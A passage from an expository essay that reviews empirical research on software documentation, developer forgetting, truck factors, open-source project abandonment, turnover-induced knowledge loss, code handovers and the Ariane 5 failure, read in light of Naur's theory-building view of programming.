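Microsoft might have had unusually poor documents or unusually helpful colleagues. For *How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (2003), Lethbridge, Singer and Forward studied a wider range of employers. They interviewed engineers at 12 companies and one government site, observed engineers at a large telecommunications company, and ran a survey with 48 respondents. Of the 45 who answered a question about whether documentation is always outdated relative to the system, 68 percent agreed at least somewhat that it is. But 81 percent agreed that documentation can be useful even when it is not the most up to date.

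These answers are compatible because some documents go out of date faster than others. A description of a system's overall structure can stay roughly true through years of small changes, while a description of one procedure may be wrong after the next edit. The engineers were more inclined to trust abstract documents. The survey also suggests that the closer a document is to the code, the more its accuracy affects whether anyone consults it. The correlation between perceived accuracy and frequency of use was 0.58 for low-level design documents but only 0.03 for specifications.

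The usefulness of documentation also depends on the task. Some 61 percent found the available documentation effective for learning a system, and 50 percent for solving problems when other developers were unavailable. Only 35 percent found it effective for maintaining a system, and 32 percent for looking up something in depth. At the telecommunications company, the engineers under observation consulted documentation in 12 of 357 logged events, or 3 percent.

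That low figure is a poor reason to write no documents, because engineers who have worked on a system for years, with colleagues beside them, need documents least. Newcomers at Microsoft were much more likely than established members to read their team's design documents, and a team that inherits a program after everyone has left consists entirely of newcomers. Half of the survey's respondents found documents effective when nobody was there to ask, which is far fewer than such a team would want but still a substantial share.

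Documents can have problems even when they are up to date. *Information Seeking & Documentation as Communication* lists some that several studies have found, including documents that are incomplete, unclear, hard to access, or unavailable in the reader's language.

### Attempts to record the reasons

Programmers have most trouble finding out why code is the way it is, so several proposals aim to record the reasons. David Parnas and Paul Clements suggested that programmers write the documents an ideal design process would have produced, even though the real process was messier. A newcomer can follow such a document more easily than a diary of false starts, but it will explain the design only if the programmers also include the designs they rejected. Design-rationale systems focus on these rejected designs. A team using one records each design question, the options it considered, and the arguments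 for and against each option.

An architecture decision record is a lighter version of the same idea. It is a short note about one decision, often kept in the same place as the code. The designers of the invented library program from earlier might have written this one:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Store a home branch and a present location for every book. |
| Circumstances | Two branches have begun to share a collection, and its books move between them every week. |
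| Rejected | A single location that changes with each move. Staff could no longer tell which branch should get a book back. |
| Consequences | Moving a book changes only its present location. Every stock count must state which of the two it uses. |

A few years later, a new programmer notices that the two entries are the same for nearly every book, and she proposes to simplify the program by dropping one. The record gives the reason for keeping both. That reason no longer applies if the two branches have stopped sharing their collection, so she will have to ask a librarian whether they still do.

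Then the county library lends the town 200 books for a year, and she has to decide what their home branch is. Until now, a book's home branch was both its owner and the place where it was shelved when not on loan. The county owns these books, but one of the town's branches shelves them. The record doesn't settle which meaning the rest of the program relies on, and the people who wrote it had no reason to consider the question. One of the original designers might quickly see which choice would upset the stock counts, but even the designer would be working it out for the first time. LaToza and colleagues left open how much of what later developers need to understand was ever explicitly considered by the original developer. Asking for more diligent record keeping won't help when the original developer considered none of it.

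The larger obstacle is the effort of keeping records. According to Venolia, recording decisions has to take less effort than the searches it saves. If a record takes ten minutes to write and somebody eventually needs one record in twenty, the team spends 200 minutes writing for each record that anybody uses. The longest search for a reason that Ko and colleagues observed lasted 21 minutes, although the end of the session cut some searches short. A team whose members sit down the hall from one another can therefore easily conclude that writing everything down is a waste. Once those people have left, a search may fail however long it lasts, and nobody can write the missing record. The people who need the answer are also not the ones who would have had to spend ten minutes recording it.

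Ko and colleagues therefore suggested recording design knowledge on demand instead of trying to capture everything. If somebody has asked a question once, somebody else may well ask it again, and the answer is already in words. This would have preserved some of what Microsoft's developers kept telling one another and never wrote down, but it can't preserve answers to questions that nobody thinks to ask until the designers have gone.

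The evidence on whether teams keep such records up to date is mixed. The interviewees at Microsoft described design documents as almost write-only. The documents helped them think a change through and get colleagues' comments, but were almost never updated afterward. In the follow-up survey, respondents said their teams had written an average of 7.6 documents about internal matters in the past year and kept 51 percent of them up to date. The figure was 61 percent for documents about matters that crossed team boundaries, perhaps because people could less easily ask someone on another team. LaToza and colleagues could not reconcile the survey with the interviews.

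Lethbridge and colleagues found that engineers maintained code comments, notes in bug-tracking systems and test cases, all of which are short and close to the work, but tended to neglect long specifications. Decision records are also short and close to the work, so engineers ought to maintain them fairly well. Each record describes a decision made at a particular time, so it needs correcting only when a later decision replaces it. But none of these studies looked at decision records specifically, and a short file can go unread as easily as a long one.

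### Authors forget too

All of this assumes that colleagues reliably retain what they know about a system. Naur assumed this too, and did not consider that a team might stay together but gradually lose its theory of the program.

Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), asked developers on ten open-source projects to pick a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, to rate how well they still knew it. The researchers compared 60 usable answers with the projects' records of who had changed what and when. They tried to fit a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had proposed:

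*R* = e^(−*t*/*s*)

Here *R* is the share of the original knowledge that remains, *t* is the number of days since the person last worked on the file, and *s* is the strength of the memory, also in days. A larger *s* means slower forgetting. For the 27 developers who had changed their file on only one day, the median *s* was 65. Setting *R* to one half gives *t* = 65 × ln 2, so by this estimate someone who works on a file once loses half of their familiarity with it in about 45 days.

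The curve did not fit developers who had returned to a file repeatedly. They often said they knew it well even months after their last change. How well developers said they knew a file correlated at 0.67 with the number of days on which they had changed it, and at 0.55 with the share of its lines that they had been the last to edit. Following other people's changes made no detectable difference to how well they said they knew it.

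The 45-day figure is rough. Each developer gave only one rating, so the curve compares different people rather than tracking how anyone's memory fades. The ratings are also opinions, which the researchers checked by asking how long the file was and when the developer had last changed it. They dropped people whose answers were far off. This guarded against careless replies, but it may also have removed some of the developers who had forgotten the most.

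Krüger and Hebig, in *What Developers (Care to) Recall* (2020), tested 17 developers' memory of systems they had worked on, then went through the answers with each developer with the code open. The developers got 80 percent right on average. They did well on the structure of the system and the purpose of a given file. Average scores ran from 55 to 75 percent on the details of single procedures, such as what inputs they needed, and fewer than half the developers could say how big a file was or when it had last changed. How well developers knew the code was not significantly related to how long ago they had last edited it.

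So people seem to forget first mostly what they can look up. This is more favorable to Naur than the 45-day figure alone, because on his account the theory lies in what the code does not contain. Krüger and Hebig also cite Kang and Hahn, who found that people forget knowledge of the domain a program serves less readily than knowledge of methods.

However, the test has weaknesses on this point. Eleven of the 17 systems had fewer than 10,000 lines, and eight had only one active developer. The developers helped mark their own answers, and answers to questions such as what a file is for were judged partly against the developers' present understanding. The interviewers asked only about the reasons for recent changes. Nobody tested whether the developers remembered why they had rejected a design three years earlier, which is the kind of knowledge that maintainers find hardest to get elsewhere.

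Authors still understand their own code better than strangers do. In the first Microsoft survey, 56 percent of the engineers had serious trouble understanding code that someone else had written, and 17 percent had serious trouble with code they had written themselves a while ago. But if programmers need repeated work on a program to remember it, keeping the original team employed is not enough to keep the program alive in Naur's sense. A team that has left a stable program untouched for years may need the same records as a stranger when someone requests a change.

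## What happens to a project when its core developers leave?

Authors who stay with a program forget parts of it, but Naur's account predicts much worse trouble when everyone who understands it leaves. Researchers can study thousands of such losses in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy. Many of these projects are hosted on the site GitHub, where a public record of every commit (a saved set of changes) shows who changed which file and when, but not who understood the code.

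Programmers worried about such losses long before anyone measured them. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology attended a meeting where the main objection to using the programming language Python was that it depended on its creator, Guido van Rossum. Just afterward, the employee posted a made-up notice of van Rossum's death to the Python mailing list. Programmers later used the term "truck factor" for the number of people whose loss, for example by being hit by a truck, would put a project in serious trouble.

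### Estimating the truck factor

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised a way to estimate this number from commits. They first score how far each developer is the author of each file:

*A* = 3.293 + 1.098*F* + 0.164*D* − 0.321 ln(1 + *C*)

Here *F* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *D* is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and *C* is the number of changes other people have made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other systems. A developer counts as a main author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file.

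Suppose Ines created the file that calculates fines in the library program and has changed it 10 times, while Tom has changed it 20 times. Ines scores about 5.05 and Tom about 5.80. Her score is 87 percent of his, so both count as main authors, even though Tom has made twice as many changes.

The truck factor is the smallest number of main authors who together cover at least half the files. To find it, the researchers repeatedly remove the developer with the most files until the remaining developers cover less than half. Suppose a program has ten files, each with one main author. One developer is the main author of four files, another of three, and three others of one each. Removing the first two leaves only three files covered, so the truck factor is 2 and those two are the core developers.

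The result depends heavily on which files the researchers count. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Mac computers, had a truck factor of 250 when they included the thousands of installation recipes contributed by users, and 2 when they didn't. The result also depends on the unit used to measure contributions. *Do Good, Stay Longer?* (2026) uses the smallest number of contributors who made half of all commits, which gives more weight to people who save their work in many small steps.

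Avelino and colleagues applied their method to 133 popular projects and found a truck factor of 1 or 2 in 65 percent of them. When they asked the projects' developers about the results, those from 84 percent of the projects that gave a clear answer agreed at least partly with the list of main authors. But developers from only 53 percent agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Most who disagreed said somebody else could take over. Some of this may be optimism, but two projects had already lost their only core developer and carried on.

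Some developers objected to the measure itself. One said that the truck factor is mostly about the loss of institutional memory, which no automatic system can measure unless all of a project's communication is public. A developer of the programming language Clojure said that even the original author has to approach old enough code with "essentially fresh eyes". So the method can count someone as a core developer after their knowledge has faded, and miss someone who learned the design by discussing it.

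### When does a project count as abandoned?

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, used this method to follow projects over time, estimating each project's core developers once a year. They counted a developer as having left if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest commit. They counted a project as abandoned once all its core developers had left, and as surviving if at least one new core developer later appeared.

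One example is the project composer/satis, with invented names for its developers. In January 2015 its only core developer was Alice, who was still active. By January 2016 it had two, Alice and Bob, but Alice had made her last commit in August 2015 and Bob his in December. The project therefore counts as abandoned from December 2015. In January 2017 a new estimate of the core developers included a third, Charlotte, so the project counts as having survived.

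By this count, nobody was in charge of composer/satis for about a year. But Charlotte must have made substantial changes before January 2017 to count as a core developer by then, so somebody was probably looking after at least part of the program while it counted as abandoned. We also can't tell from the commits whether she wrote to Alice and Bob, worked out their design from the code, or replaced it with her own. The difference would have mattered to Naur, who recommended that any team inheriting a dead program start afresh.

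A year without commits is also an imperfect sign that a developer has left. Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year limit and found that 18 percent of core developers had at some point paused for longer and then returned. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (Calefato, Gerosa and colleagues, 2021) studied 538 core developers in 18 organisations, using a broader definition of core. All of them had taken breaks, and about 45 percent had at some point disengaged completely for at least a year. After a break that long, their chance of resuming was between 21 and 26 percent.

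Some developers who had stopped committing were still reviewing other people's changes and managing bug reports. A program can therefore still be alive in Naur's sense after its core developers stop committing, because a reviewer who understands it can control changes without writing code. The researchers had labelled the longest periods of inactivity "dead", but changed the label to "gone" after developers objected that some people come back.

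### Two counts that disagree

Avelino and colleagues took the 500 projects with the most stars, GitHub's mark of users' approval, in each of six programming languages, and kept 1,932 after removing unsuitable ones. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *Myth* with a far larger set of more ordinary projects and got very different results.

| | Avelino and colleagues, 2019 | Nourry and colleagues, 2024 |
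|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Choice of projects | Among the 500 with the most stars in their language | At least 20 stars, 10 contributors and two years of history |
| Abandoned at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (89.65%) |
| Survived, as a share of those abandoned | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |
| Age of survivors when abandoned | Younger than the others | Older than the others |

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of projects. A very popular program has many users, including some programmers whose own work depends on it. A program with 20 stars may have nobody like that. The 2019 study also picked projects by their popularity at the time, and a project whose only developer left in the first year would rarely have become that popular. In the larger set, 70 percent of the projects that lost all their core developers first lost them within three years of starting.

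The two studies also describe different rules for deciding when a developer has left. Under the 2019 rule, core developers count as gone only if someone commits to the project at least a year after they stop, so a project that falls silent when its only developer stops never counts as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues describe counting a developer as gone after a year without commits, whether or not anyone else is still committing. If they applied this rule as described, they would have included the silent projects, which would raise the share abandoned and lower the share that survived. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap this explains.

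In a study by Nourry and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the open-source projects that lost all their core developers never attracted another. In their full title, they call it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, but their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that such losses are normal and mostly affect small projects with one main author.

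The disagreement about age may also come from the choice of projects. In the popular set, the median survivor was three years old when its core developers left, and the median non-survivor was four. Avelino and colleagues suggested that the older projects were either finished or had failed to attract anyone. In the larger set, survivors were older, and Nourry and colleagues suggested that those projects had had more time to gather users who might take over. Both explanations could be right. Popular projects have users even when young, so among them age may mainly raise the chance that a project is finished or out of fashion. Among ordinary projects, age may instead be a sign that somebody found the program useful. Neither study tested these explanations.

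In 86 percent of the surviving projects in the 2019 study, one new core developer was enough. In 52 percent of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left. In 41 percent, all of them were newcomers who made their first commit afterward, and the other 7 percent had some of each. The newcomers are relevant to Naur's claim about revival, but they may still have spoken with the old developers.

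### Did they leave because the project was over?

Projects can stop because their core developers leave, but developers also leave because a project has stopped, and we usually can't tell from commits alone which came first. *MALTA* (2026), a paper on how to detect abandoned software, reports a survey of developers who had formally closed their projects. Their two most common reasons were that other programs had superseded theirs and that their own had evolved into a successor. In both cases, the team may still have understood its program well but no longer needed it.

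The Point Cloud Library, a large program with 2,204 files, had six core developers. Five had made their last commits by May 2014, and the sixth made his or her last in June 2015. Most of the work on the library was done before then. A nonprofit that had supported the project financially stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014. The departures may have crippled the project, or the loss of financial support may have caused the departures.

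Avelino and colleagues checked whether the 187 projects that did not survive were simply finished. They read the projects' introductory files and found only one that its developers described as complete. This is weak evidence that the others were unfinished, because developers seldom announce that nobody needs their program any more. The projects also received a median of 126 further commits from minor contributors, which may have been enough for a program that needed little more work.

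*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) found that projects with more core authors were less likely to go dormant, after allowing for the number of commits and the size of the community. A larger team may preserve a program's theory when one member leaves. But a program that scientists badly need will also attract more authors and keep them longer, so demand could explain both the larger team and the project's survival.

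### What helps the people who take over?

In their 2016 survey, Avelino and colleagues asked developers which practices would reduce the impact of losing a project's main authors. Documentation came first with 36 mentions, followed by an active community with 15, and automatic tests and readable code with 10 each.

Three years later, Avelino and colleagues asked the people who had become core developers of abandoned projects which characteristics and practices of the project had helped them contribute. Of the 33 who replied, 12 mentioned friendly and active owners or members, the most common answer. Only two mentioned clean and well-designed code, and documentation is not on the list of answers.

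The two surveys asked different questions, so this is weaker support for Naur than it looks. The first asked what would protect a project, and the second what had helped particular people contribute. Someone who finds good documentation may take it for granted and remember a kind reply instead. A friendly owner can also help without explaining anything about the program, by accepting changes quickly or giving a newcomer permission to make them. Five respondents named lack of that permission as a barrier, second only to lack of time, which seven named. Three mentioned their own lack of experience, and nobody appears to have named trouble understanding the code as a separate barrier.

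The questionnaire also went only to people who had succeeded in taking over a project. Those who gave up because they found the code impossible to understand might have had much more to say about missing documentation.

The replies, however, show a flaw in the label "abandoned". If active owners or members helped new maintainers, then some projects still had knowledgeable people after their core developers stopped committing. In Naur's terms, such a project may never have died. One respondent said that the existing maintainer's responsiveness was the key factor. Homebrew-cask had lost its only core developer by 2015, and one of its developers credited help from both comprehensive documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules.

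### Counting files instead of people

Large projects usually lose a few people every month rather than all their core developers at once, and each departure leaves some files that nobody remaining has worked on. Peter Rigby and colleagues proposed a way to count these files in 2016. Nassif and Robillard explain the method and test it on eight open-source projects in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*.

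The measure assigns each line of code to the last person who changed it. A line counts as abandoned if that person has left the project, and a file counts as abandoned if at least 90 percent of its lines are. Developers count as having left after their last commit. The researchers ignore the latest year of the record because developers who seem to have left during that year may only have paused. They count the files that became abandoned in each three-month period.

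Rigby and colleagues borrowed two further figures from finance, where analysts worry more about rare disasters than about average losses. One is the 95th percentile, the number of files that a project loses or exceeds in only 5 percent of periods. The other is the average loss in those worst periods. These are the results for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser:

| Files abandoned in three months | Rigby and colleagues | Nassif and Robillard |
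|---|---|---|
| Median | 132 | 194 |
| Mean | 194 | 268 |
| 95th percentile | 444 | 682 |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 709 | 700 |

Nassif and Robillard attribute the differences to the periods the two studies covered. Both studies found that a very bad quarter is much worse than an average one, by a factor of 3.7 in the original and 2.6 in the replication. In the other seven projects, the worst 5 percent of quarters averaged between 1.9 and 11.4 times the mean. These extremes are rough. The replication had only 22 quarters for Chromium, and 5 percent of that is about a single quarter, so the researchers estimated the tail from a smooth curve fitted to the data.

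The basic assumption is that only the last person to change a line understands it. Suppose Ines was the last to change 92 of the 100 lines in the file that handles fines, and she leaves. The file now counts as abandoned, even if Tom reviewed every change and could explain all of it. A new colleague then runs a tool that tidies the spacing on 15 of Ines's lines. That leaves her with 77 lines, so the file no longer counts as abandoned, although the newcomer may never have read it. Nassif and Robillard acknowledge that reviewers and documentation experts may know a module in detail without committing much. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, a review of the original study, Wilson (2021) also doubts that file changes capture who knows what, but offers no better measure.

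In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more, and in five, more than half did. Nobody may dare to touch some of these files, while others may simply work. Several developers in the 2016 truck-factor survey said that losing the author of a very stable file is no concern, because nobody expects to need that author again. A count of untouched files therefore includes both harmless losses and losses that will cause problems once somebody asks for a change.

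Developers who take over abandoned files usually know the project already. According to Wilson, 81 percent of the developers who took over files in a project at the telecommunications company Avaya had at least a year's experience, as did 54 percent at Chrome. Newcomers in their first three months took over only 16 percent of Chrome's abandoned files. So most of these files passed to people who could have learned the wider design from its authors, even if they had never edited those files.

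Both Rigby and colleagues, and Nassif and Robillard, also simulated what would happen if developers left at random. The simulated losses were generally larger than the real ones, probably because people who have written much of a program are less likely to leave it. Linux was an exception in the replication. A truck factor doesn't account for how likely people are to leave, since it is based only on what would happen if the most important ones did.

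### Do departures cause defects?

Naur expected that people who lacked a program's theory would damage its structure when they changed it, but researchers can more easily count defects. Audris Mockus studied a large telephone-switching program at Avaya and published the results in 2010. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011), recent departures were associated with a higher probability that customers would report defects. An influx of newcomers was not, perhaps because they got simple tasks at first.

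This is what Naur would predict, but the departures came when layoffs were widespread at Avaya and the company was experimenting with outsourcing, as Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) note in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*. Layoffs can damage software by removing people who know it, but also by leaving those who remain overworked or demoralised. Mockus also found that closeness to an organisational change was associated with lower quality, which fits either explanation.

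In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern in five projects. They measured how much code newcomers, leavers and continuing members had changed in each module of a project before a particular release. They then identified bug fixes made after the release, reading the commits by hand because automatic methods were too inaccurate. Modules where newcomers had been more active tended to need more fixes for their size, with a clear correlation in three of the five projects. The activity of people who had since left did not correlate significantly with bug fixes in any of the projects.

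The contrast may arise because a company can give newcomers simple tasks, while open-source newcomers mostly choose their own. It may also reflect who leaves. In these projects, between 8 and 19 percent of all developers stayed long enough to count as continuing members, so many of those who left had probably never learned much of the program's theory.

But the result for newcomers is also hard to interpret, because the activity of continuing members correlated with bug fixes too in four of the five projects. Any module that people change a lot may need more fixes, whoever makes the changes. The researchers tried to separate the effects statistically but could not.

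Defects are also a poor measure of the decay that Naur described. Nobody would have reported a defect when the library's programmer entered the school as a borrower, because the harm appeared only later, as extra work. A study that found no rise in defects after a departure could therefore miss the damage that mattered most to Naur.

### What people notice when a colleague has gone

Interviews can reveal information that commit records leave out. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies about times when they had needed knowledge that only one or a few colleagues had, or that people had forgotten or lost. He found 41 situations in which a team had lost knowledge because someone left, and described them along three dimensions.

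When people know a colleague is about to retire, they can ask questions and plan. One executive had a departing developer pick out the most relevant past changes and walk him through them, and the team later used those changes as a model. The legally required notice period is not always long enough for this. One developer said two weeks' notice was hard because the person leaving had just built a new function that nobody else knew.

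Departures may also be complete or partial. After a partial departure, the team can still reach the person, including someone who has left the company. One retired developer left his contact details and offered to write down what his successors should know, now that he had time. A departure can be complete even if the developer stays at the company, since people who had moved to another team sometimes looked at their old work and said they remembered nothing about it. Some remaining team members were reluctant to bother a former colleague at all, which made a partial departure complete in practice.

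Departures can also be temporary or partial. Even a holiday can leave a team unable to handle a request that only the absent person understands. In another case, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours of work a month. The developers stayed in charge of the program but forgot things they had never written down.

The truck factor assumes that a departure is sudden, complete and permanent. Robillard suggests that such departures do the most harm, though he did not measure it. Naur likewise wrote about a team that dissolves, rather than one whose former members still answer some questions. A program can be close to death for requests about one part and healthy for the rest, depending on who has left and who can still be reached. Planned transfers between teams are different again because everyone knows about the departure in advance.

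The interviewees lacked the kinds of knowledge that Naur's account would lead us to expect maintainers to lack. When a customer complained about a program's behaviour, the maintainers could see what the code did, but they didn't always know whether the code or the customer was right. One software architect said that sometimes only the original designer could judge whether a request was consistent with a feature's design. Others had to guess why the original developers had ignored some cases.

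Documents sometimes filled the gap. The same architect said that his team had no problem when it had a document explaining the feature. Most comments were less favourable. People could not find the documents, or had to search an hour-long recording for one answer. In one case, a departing colleague's recordings had been deleted. One developer needed an expert's help to find a document. A manager who had taken notes but had never run the program later had to work out what her own notes meant.

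People who had no documents or colleagues to consult rebuilt the knowledge by running the program step by step, reading old fault reports and meeting daily to work out how it behaved. At a small accounting software company, the team interviewed accountants as well as the original developer, because much of what it needed to know concerned the work that the program supported. One developer spent three or four days, often more than eight hours a day, just locating a problem. One manager said that his team had known only what the software was supposed to do, and had wasted much more time than it would have if the expert had been there from the start.

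These accounts show that people can recover at least enough knowledge to solve a particular problem, but not how often they do. Robillard asked for cases where knowledge was missing, so cases where a developer was easily replaced were unlikely to come up. People also couldn't describe reasons they had lost without realising it. A maintainer who fixes a fault after four days of work knows that the fault is gone, but there may be nobody left who can say whether the repair fits the design.

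## What is lost when a system is handed over or reused?

When a company plans to move a program from one team to another, the old team is usually still there to answer questions. If Naur was right that people pass on a theory through contact, a handover with plenty of contact should go much better than one that relies on documents. A few researchers have studied how such handovers affect software quality and the speed of work.

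### Moving a product to another site

In *Software Product Transfers*, Šmite and Wohlin (2010) studied transfers at Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications equipment maker. In a transfer, one site hands its work over to another, whereas in the more familiar kind of global development several sites share it. Some of Collins's laser builders had commercial reasons to keep secrets from each other, but Ericsson's sites belonged to the same company and had none. The transfers were still hard, and practices borrowed from single-site projects did not necessarily work. This is not surprising if most programmers get their answers as Microsoft's developers did, by asking nearby colleagues, because a team that works this way has written little that it can send to another site.

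*Understanding the Impact on Software Quality for Evolving Systems*, a thesis that draws on defect records and measures of how a program's size and complexity change, advises companies to expect quality to fall during and immediately after a transfer. To soften the fall, it suggests steps such as handing over responsibilities gradually and having more than one site work on the product. This advice agrees with a finding in *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (Shafiq, Mayr-Dorn and colleagues, 2022) that open-source teams became less familiar with a subject when the person who knew it best left abruptly.

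Naur would have recommended a gradual handover too, but its success would not show that he was right about the need for contact with the old team. A gradual handover gives newcomers more time with the code as well as with the old team. They also start on a small part of the program while experts look after the rest, so there would be fewer defects for a while even if the newcomers learned nothing from anyone. The experts may also catch bad designs before they reach customers, as group A did for group B.

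A gradual handover is also expensive, because the company pays two teams while it lasts. A manager who compares only the salaries at the two sites will miss that expense and the costs of travel, training and the new team's slower work.

### How productive are successors?

Audris Mockus had measured what happens when code changes hands at Avaya before his 2010 study of departures there. *Succession* (Mockus, 2009) starts from a view of programs almost opposite to Naur's. Mockus regarded code as functional knowledge because it needs only a computer to run it, while a literary work needs a person to interpret it. "Developers are transient, but the code is everlasting," he wrote. But he also said that developers can have a lasting effect in two ways, by changing the code and by training their successors.

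Mockus combined Avaya's staff directory with its records, some dating back to 1990, of who had changed which file. He looked for pairs of developers in which one had taken over code from the other, and called the earlier developer the mentor and the later one the follower, even if they had never communicated. The best of his four methods for finding a follower's mentor takes each file that a candidate worked on before the follower did, calculates the two developers' combined share of its changes, and adds up these shares. The candidate with the highest total counts as the mentor. Suppose a file in the library program has had 20 changes, 10 by Ines and then 6 by a newcomer. The file adds 16/20, or 0.8, to Ines's total as the newcomer's possible mentor.

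To check this, Mockus used interviews to identify the real mentors of ten followers. Out of about 150 candidates for each follower, the real mentor ranked first for two followers and in the top ten for seven. This is far better than chance, but if the ten are typical, the method often picks someone other than the real mentor.

Mockus then modelled the productivity of 1,012 pairs, dividing the follower's number of changes per month by the mentor's. These are the estimated effects on that ratio, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

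| Circumstance | Effect on the follower's productivity relative to the mentor's |
|---|---|
| The work moves offshore | About half (0.42 to 0.67) |
| The code was not the mentor's main project | About half (0.40 to 0.64) |
| The mentor had worked on few products | Down to about half (0.38 to 0.64) |
| The product is medium-sized rather than small | About two-thirds (0.52 to 0.77) |
| The product is large rather than small | About a third (0.21 to 0.42) |
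| The mentor has several followers | Falls roughly with the square root of their number |
| The transfer happened later | No significant change |

The effects multiply, so the ratio for a large product that moves offshore would be about a sixth of the ratio for a small one that stays. Mockus had expected the company to get better at offshoring with practice, but found no sign that it had.

Mockus summed up the first effect by saying that a company needs two people offshore to replace one, but his model compares offshore followers with other followers, not with their own mentors. Another of his talks, *Transfer of Code Ownership, Implicit Teams, and Organizational Tomography*, compares followers with their mentors at three sites. Followers were much less productive than their mentors even when both worked at the same site, making 0.41, 0.43 and 0.24 times as many changes. When they worked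 at different sites, the ratio ranged from 0.11 to 0.29.

The way Mockus chose the mentors probably exaggerates the difference between them and their followers. The method gives a higher score to somebody who has made many changes to a file, so it tends to pick prolific developers as mentors. The mentors may also have worked on the programs when the code was new and there was more to write. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that much of the mentors' theory never reached their followers.

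From Naur's point of view, changes per month are a doubtful measure of productivity. By this measure, the library's programmer who entered the school as a borrower and had to keep writing exceptions would look more productive than the colleague who entered it as a fourth branch.

When a mentor has four followers, each is about half as productive as a mentor's only follower would be. This could be because each gets less of the mentor's time, which would be evidence that contact matters, or because four people are sharing work that had kept one person busy. Mockus started from a theory of how newcomers learn an organisation's culture, and expected followers who preserve the established ways of working to be slower, because they have to learn from the mentor's example. In Naur's account, such learning keeps the program alive. A low ratio could therefore mean either that the follower learned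 too little from the mentor or that the follower was putting effort into learning.

None of these studies separates the effect of personal contact from the effect of documents. Companies have little reason to run an experiment that would, since a manager who still has the old team is unlikely to forbid people to talk to it. The studies support a more modest conclusion, that a transfer can go badly even when the people who know the program are still employed.

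### Ariane 5

A program can also be reused for a new purpose while its makers are still in business. Such reuse led to a well-known failure on 4 June 1996, when Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, an earlier rocket that was still flying.

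Part of the software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north, assuming that the rocket was standing still. Its results meant nothing after lift-off, but the designers of earlier Ariane rockets let it run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. If controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds, this gave the ground equipment time to take back control without losing the alignment. A new alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss the chance to launch that day. Controllers had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the software would be the same as on the earlier rockets. The board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

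The alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large for the 16-bit format and the conversion failed.

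The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, broke up and destroyed itself. If the units had kept working for about ten more seconds, the alignment function would have switched itself off.

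The designers had considered this kind of error. They wanted to use no more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity, so they did not protect every conversion. Their analysis found seven variables that might overflow, and they added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, reasoning that physical limits or a large margin of safety would keep the values small enough. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision.

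The code contained no reference to the reason. The board praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents, but found that their volume had "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" the assumption from any outside reviewer. As with Naur's group B, extensive documentation did not ensure that readers would find the page they needed.

### Which ability was missing?

Someone with a full theory of the software could have related the 16-bit limit to Ariane 4's flight path, explained why the conversion had no protection, and seen that this explanation no longer held for a faster rocket. These match the three abilities Naur described, and the project lacked some of them more than others.

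The third was most clearly missing. Ariane 5's flight path placed a new demand on the software, and the people involved did not recognise this. They had even agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification. Their view was reasonable in one respect, because measuring a rocket's movement is the same task on either rocket. But for the alignment function, which was still running for no good reason, the important difference was how fast each rocket accelerated.

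The second ability was partly present. The designers had a reason for leaving the conversion unprotected, and the partners had accepted it, but an outside reviewer could not easily find that reason.

The original designers had probably never fully worked out part of what the Ariane 5 project needed to know, so that part was not lost in the reuse. The board saw no evidence that they had used any flight path to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that they had not fully understood which values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. Their assumption happened to hold on Ariane 4, much as the laser builders happened to copy a short lead without knowing that it mattered.

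The case also shows a limit to what contact with a program's designers can do. The unit's supplier was still at work and Ariane 4 was still flying with nearly the same software, so the program does not look dead in Naur's sense. The board did not report whether the individual designers were still there, but if they were, somebody could have asked them about the conversion. People ask such questions only if they suspect a problem, though, and everyone had accepted that the unit worked.

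### Would a test have been enough?

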